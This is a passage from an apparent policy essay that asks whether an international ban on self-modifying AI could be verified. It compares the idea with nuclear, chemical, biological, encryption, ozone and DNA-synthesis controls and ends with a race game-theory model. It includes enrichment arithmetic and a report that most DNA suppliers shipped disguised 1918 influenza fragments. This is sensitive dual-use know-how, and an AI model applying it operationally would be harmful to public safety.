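South Africa would be the tenth nuclear-armed state if it had kept its weapons. It built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the program two years later. Inspectors then compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the remaining uranium. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up, and its motives were mainly political. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and apartheid was about to collapse.

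The worst failure of supplier controls began in the 1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. He used them to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb, then sold parts and designs to Iran and Libya. Iraq turned down his offer because it feared a sting. Britain and the United States later persuaded Libya to dismantle its program.

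Inspectors in North Korea found evidence of a problem early, but other governments failed to stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 the inspectors found that samples did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after that finding. Other governments tried negotiation and sanctions, but an attack was very risky because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery.

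Iran has tested both the detection of violations and the response to them. Its enrichment program ran in secret for more than 15 years before opponents of the government exposed it in 2002. A 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day and the United States joined on June 22, according to the IAEA report that Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) reproduces in Persian.

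The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to Gulf News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for about 17 months.

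In its November report, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). That does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. In March the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, thought that roughly half of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still in tunnels at Isfahan, and the agency had found no sign of an organized weapons program (Asia Today, *IAEA, 이스파한에 고농축 우라늄 있을 것*). Iran was still a treaty member that October, though its parliament was preparing to consider withdrawal (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Talks with the United States were deadlocked at the start of December (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts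 to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

Before the war, inspectors could say how much enriched uranium Iran had and how enriched it was. The attacks destroyed machines, but afterward nobody outside Iran could account for the material. An AI agreement enforced by bombing data centers would have the same problem, since someone could have copied a model's weights elsewhere beforehand.

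Nuclear inspectors have a good but short record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the strongest non-proliferation system, which combines full inspections with the Additional Protocol. Weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed secret facilities. But the strongest system had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three and inspectors caught them all, even a system that missed 63 percent of violations would have about a 5 percent chance of doing as well (0.37³). The record also omits any violations that nobody has discovered.

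### How enrichment became cheap and easy to hide

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Either process separates very little in one pass, so engineers connect many stages in a chain.

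An enrichment stage's separation factor is the amount by which it can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Wood and colleagues put it at no more than 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 requires multiplying the ratio by about 1,250. A centrifuge plant can do this in about 40 stages, since 1.2³⁹ is about 1,220, while a diffusion plant needs at least 1,800.

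Electricity use fell just as sharply. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which count the work done regardless of the machine, much as FLOP do in computing. The formula is

work = *P* × V(*x*ₚ) + *W* × V(*x*_w) − *F* × V(*x*_f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in them. For one bomb a year the calculation goes as follows:

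1. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent.
2. Making it from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent left in the waste, takes about 5,400 SWU.
3. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the plant would draw an average of 1.5 megawatts all year.
4. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU and would draw 31 kilowatts.

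Thirty-one kilowatts would run about 44 H100s. Wood and colleagues give a similar ratio for the buildings. Diffusion plants use 10,000 watts per square meter, while centrifuge plants use about 160, comparable to a food-service business. Infrared cameras cannot identify a centrifuge plant, and instruments that detect leaking gas are useless more than a few kilometers away.

The cost of enriching uranium has also fallen. A 2014 article by the nuclear-policy researcher R. Scott Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), compares an early plant that used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit with a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would need a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians and one diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, which is less than a thousand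 H100s cost in 2025.

Centrifuges also shortened the warning time. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, so operators can feed low-enriched uranium back through a civilian plant and start making weapons-grade material within days. Most of the enrichment work has already gone into making the low-enriched uranium. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 60 separative work units per bomb, roughly 1 percent of the total, if the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235. Similarly, someone violating AI restrictions can skip most of the training by starting with a capable open model.

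The best centrifuges kept improving. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's partners raised output per machine from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004. If that took about 40 years, output grew around 12 percent a year, far below the 36 percent for AI chips. New nuclear states also gained little from these improvements, because they mostly copied early designs. Kemp's explanation, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that the technology countries needed stayed the same while their own industrial abilities grew. In AI, both the methods and potential violators' abilities are improving.

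The inspection system adapted slowly. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe demonstrated a workable centrifuge in the United States around 1960, and the Additional Protocol came 37 years later. For much of that time only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges, so few people noticed that the inspections were inadequate for them. Even after the shock of Iraq, governments took six years to agree on stronger rules. If AI algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 700 in six years.

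### Why so few states built the bomb

Better hardware has made enrichment cheaper, but it has not led to dozens of nuclear states. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help. According to Nextgov, he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal resources, and that access to technology had stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He concluded that policy may have to return to addressing countries' motives.

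Kemp may understate how hard it is to build centrifuges. Iraq started its centrifuge program in 1987 and had help from several German engineers, but the program floundered and by January 1991 had only tested a modified Urenco design. Libya bought parts from Khan but never got a working plant. Still, many more countries could have built a bomb than did, so technical barriers cannot be the main reason the others didn't.

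Alliances are a strong alternative to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea with its own nuclear weapons, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret weapons work. Many other countries had no enemy that made a bomb worth the expense. Treaty membership is poor evidence of the treaty's effect, because India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted the bomb, never joined. The treaty probably helped most with countries that were willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbors did, since inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbors were complying.

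The nuclear case weakens the argument that a restriction must fail once the technology becomes cheap. But the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons is weaker support for an AI ban than it seems, because few governments gain money or everyday benefits from a bomb.

### Chips, training runs and weights

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually match chips with enriched uranium, training runs with nuclear tests, and model weights with the weapons themselves.

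| AI | Nuclear counterpart | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Enriched uranium | Few producers, and inspectors can count the output | Chips are not used up and can do many kinds of work |
| Training run | Nuclear test | A distinct event that an agreement can ban | A run sends out no shock wave |
| Weights | Weapon | The finished product a violator wants | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

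A chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium. Wood and colleagues point out that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make uranium for dozens of bombs a year, just as a data center that answers users' questions could also train a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors can detect such misuse more easily, because a sample shows how enriched the uranium is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behavior in an AI system in advance.

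Nuclear physics also keeps the significant quantity fairly stable. Critics think the official figures are too high for a skilled bomb designer, but the true amount does not fall every year. If it fell by a factor of 3 annually, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may, 25 kilograms would become about 100 grams in five years, and inspectors would need far more precise instruments.

The main difference between nuclear tests and training runs is that tests can be detected from much farther away. Baker describes an international network of about 300 sensor stations that picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions. A training run only uses electricity and gives off heat at its own site. But a country can also build nuclear weapons without testing them. South Africa never tested its bombs, and Pakistan is thought to have been able to build one about a decade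 before its 1998 tests. Inspectors could not have relied on detecting explosions to discover those programs in time.

The largest difference is that model weights can be copied. Inspectors could check South Africa's disarmament because a kilogram of uranium is in only one place. If a company deletes a model in front of inspectors, they cannot know whether another copy exists. Iran's missing uranium is enough for about ten bombs, whereas one stolen set of weights can run on any number of computers. An AI agreement would therefore have to focus on stopping anyone from training dangerous models. Nuclear blueprints can also be copied, as Khan showed, but his customers still needed machines and uranium. Controlling chips would similarly limit what someone could do with stolen weights, though a small cluster is enough to run many models.

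A ban on self-modifying AI would also differ from the non-proliferation treaty by forbidding something profitable in itself, since laboratories use AI to build the products they sell. Governments could accept the treaty partly because it banned only bombs and let them keep nuclear power. Wood and colleagues consider the centrifuge essentially impossible to abandon because it is the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. Even a country that paid three times the market price to enrich its own uranium would raise the cost of its nuclear electricity by less than 10 percent, so it can justify having a plant at little extra cost.

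Companies lead AI development, whereas governments own or closely supervise most of the nuclear industry. Baker still counts the need to restrict both governments and companies as a similarity between the two cases. The IAEA already inspects privately owned plants, so private ownership alone does not rule out inspection.

### When inspection looks like espionage

The first attempt at nuclear control failed before any inspections took place. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onward. American officials had concluded that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear programs. Under the plan, no great power could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

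The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and destroyed before controls began. Under Baruch's schedule, it would have opened its territory and stopped its own program while the United States still had the only bombs. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approval had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. An AI treaty would face the same dispute over sequence if the leading country kept its most capable models while others opened their data centers.

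By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over a much smaller intrusion, on-site inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt the government could accept, and neither came from a technical calculation, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Inspections were also opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors, and both countries continued testing underground for decades.

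Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory from this problem. In their model one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so many weaknesses that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces. If *m* is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, an agreement is possible only when

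*m* needed to deter cheating ≤ *m* ≤ highest *m* that is safe for the inspected state

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states would always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. However tempting it was to cheat, they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The model treats the financial cost of inspections as negligible, but in Gan's AI model that cost eventually ends the agreement. An AI treaty could face both problems at once, if inspections revealed more than compliance and also became too expensive.

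Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programs. That office also protected his life, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

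The theory also explains why some agreements succeeded. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were visible to spies, but not aircraft, whose civilian factories could quickly switch to military work. In the 1980s, American negotiators first demanded missile inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that they could not accept the same access to their own sites. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles worked with more limited inspections. It let the Americans inspect one Soviet production plant with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

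Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said during the negotiations, which weakens this evidence because officials who opposed an agreement for other reasons could also cite espionage. But the pattern holds across very different weapons, and it suggests that hardware progress narrows the range of acceptable monitoring. Coe and Vaynman expect that as equipment gets smaller, production gets faster and the work more closely resembles civilian work, inspections will have to be more intrusive to give the same confidence. In their model, that raises the minimum level of monitoring while the safe maximum stays the same, until no level is acceptable.

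AI data centers are large and visible, which makes them easier to monitor, but inspections could expose secrets because the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the army. *War on the Rocks* warns that even limited reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country can gather its computing power. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same data, including old data they had stored. The article therefore proposes that the inspected party be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Whether that can work against a capable government is unproven.

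### Baker's lessons for an AI treaty

Baker is more optimistic, but only if governments prepare. He compared the likely obstacles to verifying rules on large AI training runs with those that nuclear negotiators had overcome, and judged an obstacle manageable if a successful nuclear agreement had faced one at least as difficult.

On secrecy, he notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Data-center addresses should be no harder to disclose. The contents of the chips are more sensitive, so engineers would first have to develop ways to check them without exposing private data and code. On cost, he roughly calculates that inspecting data centers would cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. That estimate covers large,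 specialized clusters and would not hold if violators could use ordinary consumer chips instead.

Baker's third lesson is that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. Non-proliferation inspectors began with research reactors and only later gained access to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI inspection system whose legal powers and methods governments can quickly extend.

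This is sensible advice, but governments had decades to learn from the nuclear system's mistakes, most of all from Iraq's nearly successful program. If a similar failure in AI would be irreversible, governments would have to give inspectors strong powers before anyone had shown that weaker ones were inadequate.

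## Biological weapons, gene editing, encryption and other restricted technologies

A project on self-modifying AI would consist mostly of experiments and code, so inspectors would have little to look for, unlike nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium. Rules on laboratories and software are therefore a closer comparison than nuclear controls. Governments and scientists have tried several such rules since the 1970s, with very different results.

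### Biological weapons, a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. The ban depends on the purpose of the work, because a laboratory that tests a plague vaccine also needs plague bacteria. The treaty has no inspectors. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), its 189 members only exchange voluntary yearly declarations about their civilian biological work.

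The Soviet Union signed the treaty while setting up the world's largest biological weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to start the program between 1969 and 1971. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon.

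Most of the Soviet biological weapons program operated under civilian cover. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that officially belonged to the Academy of Sciences, two civilian ministries or a pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in the program at its peak. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a violation and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but no inspector had the right to visit the site. Other governments learned the full scale of the program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

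This is discouraging for anyone relying on informants to expose a secret state project. If an average of 12,500 people, half the low estimate for the program's peak, worked in it from 1973 to 1989, they put in 200,000 person-years before the first defection. In the earlier example of a 200-member AI project, each member had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, about 2,000 times the Soviet rate. At the Soviet rate, the project's chance of exposure would be about one in 1,000 per year. The comparison is harsh because a Soviet informant had to escape abroad and most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, but a government hiding an AI project could copy those methods.

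Without inspections, American compliance did little to reassure the Soviet side. President Nixon ended the US program in 1969, and journalists watched the army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 Soviet officials toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued. Inspections might not have changed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth but did not necessarily pass it on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects.

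Technical progress weakened the Biological Weapons Convention by making the weapons more attractive. The older Soviet program used natural germs, and by the late 1960s some defense officials considered it ineffective. Genetic engineering raised the prospect of deadlier and hardier strains, and the program grew enormously. A breakthrough in AI could similarly renew a government's interest in research it had given up.

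Biological weapons have not spread widely. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. Armies also had good military reasons to avoid these weapons, because germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to strengthen it since the 1990s, but talks on a binding protocol stopped in 2001. By August 2026, a working group that decides by consensus had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of a new report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group had five working days left, in December, to agree on the rest, and Italy's ambassador warned that the process could collapse. Part of the disputed text concerned only what future discussions of verification might cover. Baker advises governments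 to start with limited AI inspections and extend them later, but the convention's members have not managed to add inspections in more than fifty years.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors. Its 193 members must declare their stockpiles, weapons plants and certain civilian activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks the declarations on site. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists that are checked with different strictness. According to NTI, a US security nonprofit, the strictest checks apply to chemicals with high military and little industrial value, and the lightest to those that industry makes in bulk.

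As Costanzi (2023) points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, the ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even one that nobody has invented yet. A new weapon is therefore illegal even before it is added to the treaty's lists. Members added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one in England. An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a shorter list of what inspectors should check.

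By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 metric tons of chemical weapons they had declared. Undeclared weapons were a harder problem, above all in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, but its forces continued to carry out chemical attacks. Costanzi cites a count of 38 attacks that killed 1,444 people in the ten months before Syria joined, and 311 that killed 517 in the years after.

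He regards the lower death toll as a success for the treaty. Ghouta accounts for most of the earlier deaths, so the comparison depends heavily on one attack. But the treaty probably limited the damage, since most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin. Syria could still obtain chlorine legally because water treatment plants need it. AI chips would pose the same problem, because a treaty would leave most of them in legal use.

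Syria had also concealed part of its program. Inspectors had doubted its declaration for years but learned much more after the government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) describes new evidence that the old government withheld information about the program's extent. In August 2026 the OPCW and the new authorities were still destroying what remained, including 42 munitions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

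Even repeated American accusations against Iran have not led to the first challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One likely reason is that a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and make the accused look innocent. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) explains that members have instead asked for improvised missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere. Those missions investigated the use or threatened use of poisons, and a poison attack leaves victims and contaminated soil, which a secret AI training run does not.

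Exercising inspection rights also requires practical preparation. By May 2025, 51 members had not named points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies the inspectors could use. Delays at the border would matter more for AI, because a violator could copy a model's weights and erase the originals within hours.

Chemical weapons have long been within reach of small groups. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which employed trained chemists, released homemade sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The ban among states has held anyway, partly because nobody expects a small amount of nerve agent to give its owner lasting power over everyone else. If an AI could give a small group that power, the same number of violations would be intolerable.

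### Two limits that scientists set themselves

In a July 1974 letter, the biologist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could produce bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but no violation is known.

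The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people met at Asilomar and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The pause was easy to obey because it was short and narrow, and biologists had plenty of other work to do. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and many depended on the same funders. Compliance became harder once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results and start again. The pause also had no effect on the Soviet military program, which was expanding its genetic engineering at the time.

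The techniques soon became cheap and common, but this did not make the rules fail. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH relaxed most of its restrictions within a few years. Biologists could learn this from small, contained experiments. AI researchers may not be able to learn as safely if the danger appears only in very capable systems.

Scientists have tried to maintain a longer restriction on editing human embryos, which changes genes that later generations inherit. Many countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to do so until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. By then the editing method CRISPR had made the work affordable for an ordinary laboratory.

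In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he had forged ethics documents, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

The punishment was an effective deterrent, since no other researcher announced such a birth in the next five years. Detection was much weaker. The authorities did not discover the project while it was under way, and several foreign scientists who knew of it did not stop it. He wanted recognition and had prepared to publicize his work. A company or army that wanted only the results would have had no reason to publicize them.

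Cheap gene-editing tools helped He Jiankui break the rule against starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, but he also needed embryos, fertility specialists and willing parents. Editing an embryo brought him no large profit or military advantage. Someone doing self-modifying AI research on a few chips needs no patients and could gain much more money or military power.

### Encryption software

The United States once classified strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were no longer than 40 bits. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to still be able to break the encryption that foreigners used.

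The export rules on encryption were clear about what they restricted, but software is easy to copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because the rules did not cover books, and anyone abroad could type or scan it back into a computer.

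Faster hardware undermined the 40-bit limit on exported encryption by making the legal products easy to break. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign customers had little reason to buy such weak protection, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales while strong products were available elsewhere. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

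Export controls on encryption delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption, since the export versions of American web browsers had weak encryption for several years, but they did not stop determined users. Published AI methods and downloadable weights are likely to escape control in the same way. Large training runs are different, because the encryption program PGP ran on any home computer, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive chips.

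### How substitutes saved the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Member countries report how much they produce and trade, and scientists can check the reported totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. Production has fallen by nearly 99 percent.

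Substitutes made it possible to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted strict limits, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then it expected to sell the alternatives. Richer members pay poorer ones to convert their factories, and limits on trade with non-members gave governments another reason to join. The treaty became easier to comply with as technical progress made the alternatives cheaper.

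One serious violation still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the substitutes. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions soon fell. Detection took about six years, which was acceptable for damage that builds up over decades but would be far too slow under most assumptions about self-modifying AI.

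AI has only partial substitutes. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars and that medical AI could be exempt. That would satisfy many customers. But while a refrigerator maker will accept any gas that works, an AI company wants to stay ahead of its competitors. If self-modifying AI makes research much faster, a slower method is not a substitute for it.

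### Mail-order DNA as a parallel to cheaper chips

Biologists can order custom DNA by sending a supplier its sequence of letters. The price fell from more than a dollar per letter in the mid-2000s to less than ten cents by the late 2010s. For the poliovirus genome, which has about 7,500 letters, that is a drop from more than $7,500 to less than $750. In 2016 a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

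Many suppliers of synthetic DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The members of an industry group founded in 2009 have all promised to do this, and the group estimates that they hold about 80 percent of the market. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers as a test, and that 36 had shipped them.

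Chip controls and DNA order screening have similar weak points. Both rely on a limited number of suppliers, and a buyer can try to get around either one by splitting a large order into small ones. Laboratories can now also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, much as gaming cards let people compute outside a data center. As DNA gets cheaper, screening becomes relatively more expensive. If an expert's review of a suspicious order costs $75, it adds 1 percent to a $7,500 order and 10 percent to a $750 one, so suppliers have a growing reason to skip it.

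DNA suppliers have a great advantage over AI inspectors, because biologists already know the sequences of the most dangerous viruses, while nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI programs. The lack of such a list is a reason to prefer MIRI's whitelist of approved code.

Cheap DNA has not yet led to a known attack with a synthetic virus, but that does not show that screening works. Growing and spreading a virus takes skills that cannot be bought with the DNA, and few people want to start an epidemic, whereas far more would want a more capable AI system.

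### The cases people forget

Any short list of precedents is biased, because people tend to remember weapons that armies built and treaties that failed better than weapons that nobody built. The United States gave up a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust," even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Governments started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Because records of such decisions are often secret or missing, restraint is probably more common than it appears from the famous cases.

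Searching for forgotten cases of restraint can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to count projects that were dropped for other reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, so abandoning them may not have been restraint. The Soviet Union dropped plans for an early computer network largely because of political infighting. It is often impossible to tell whether a government gave up something valuable or just decided it would not work.

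The reasons behind past restraint matter more than the number of cases. Governments found it easier to cancel a technology when it needed many years of work to become useful, when a single institution controlled it or when the public found it repellent. AI companies can sell a product at nearly every stage of development, and no single institution could cancel the research. The longer list is good evidence against the claim that people always build what they can, but most of the technologies on it were easier to restrict than AI.

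### The regimes compared

The ratings below are rough judgments. The rows run approximately from the rule that held best to the one that held worst, with the AI ban last for comparison.

| Rule | Clear object | Physical trace | Number of actors | Speed of technical change | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | High | Strong, in the air worldwide | Few producers, many users | Slow | Low once substitutes existed |
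| Recombinant DNA pause | Fairly high | Weak | Few laboratories | Fast | Low |
| Norm against editing embryos | High | Weak until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Fast | Low |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | High | Strong for reactors, weak for small centrifuge plants | Dozens of capable states | Slow | High for a few states |
| Chemical weapons ban | Fairly high | Moderate, strong after an attack | Many states and companies | Slow | Moderate |
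| Biological weapons ban | Low, because it depends on purpose | Weak | Many states and laboratories | Fast | Low for most states, high in Soviet eyes |
| Encryption export controls | High | Almost none | Anyone with a computer | Fast | High |
| Ban on self-modifying AI | Low | Strong for large training runs, weak for small experiments | Few at the largest scale, many at the smallest | Very fast | Very high |

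Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, but they rule out some simple explanations. A clear object is not enough to make a rule hold, since the encryption rule had one and failed. A rule can also survive rapid technical change, since biologists kept the DNA pause while their field was changing quickly. Of the five features, the value of cheating best matches the order of the rows. It was low under the three rules that held best and high under the one that collapsed.

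That is bad for an AI ban, where cheating has the highest value in the table. The skeptic's fifth premise is that AI research has nothing like a nuclear program's materials and plants for inspectors to check. This is wrong about large training runs, which leave a trace at least as strong as a centrifuge plant's, but close to right about small experiments. The nearest precedent for small experiments is the biological weapons ban, which most governments appear to have kept and one violated for about two decades.

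## Whether governments and companies would comply

The skeptic's fourth premise is that governments and companies would secretly break a ban on self-modifying AI or refuse to accept one. How tempted they are depends on what they expect to gain. A government has a strong reason to build a self-improving system first if it thinks the system will obey it, but much less reason if it expects to lose control of the system, because it would be among the victims.

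### The race as a game

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. A country gets 3 points if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these numbers in *Against racing to AGI* to represent the view of people who favor racing. A country does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

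The result changes if a race can produce a system that nobody controls. Suppose each country loses 10 points if such a system is built, whoever builds it, and the chance of this is 20 percent if one country races and 25 percent if both do. A country that races alone then gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2 points on average.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Points if AI stays under control | Points if a race may end in loss of control |
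|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 1.2 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | −2 |
| Race | Race | 2 | −1 |

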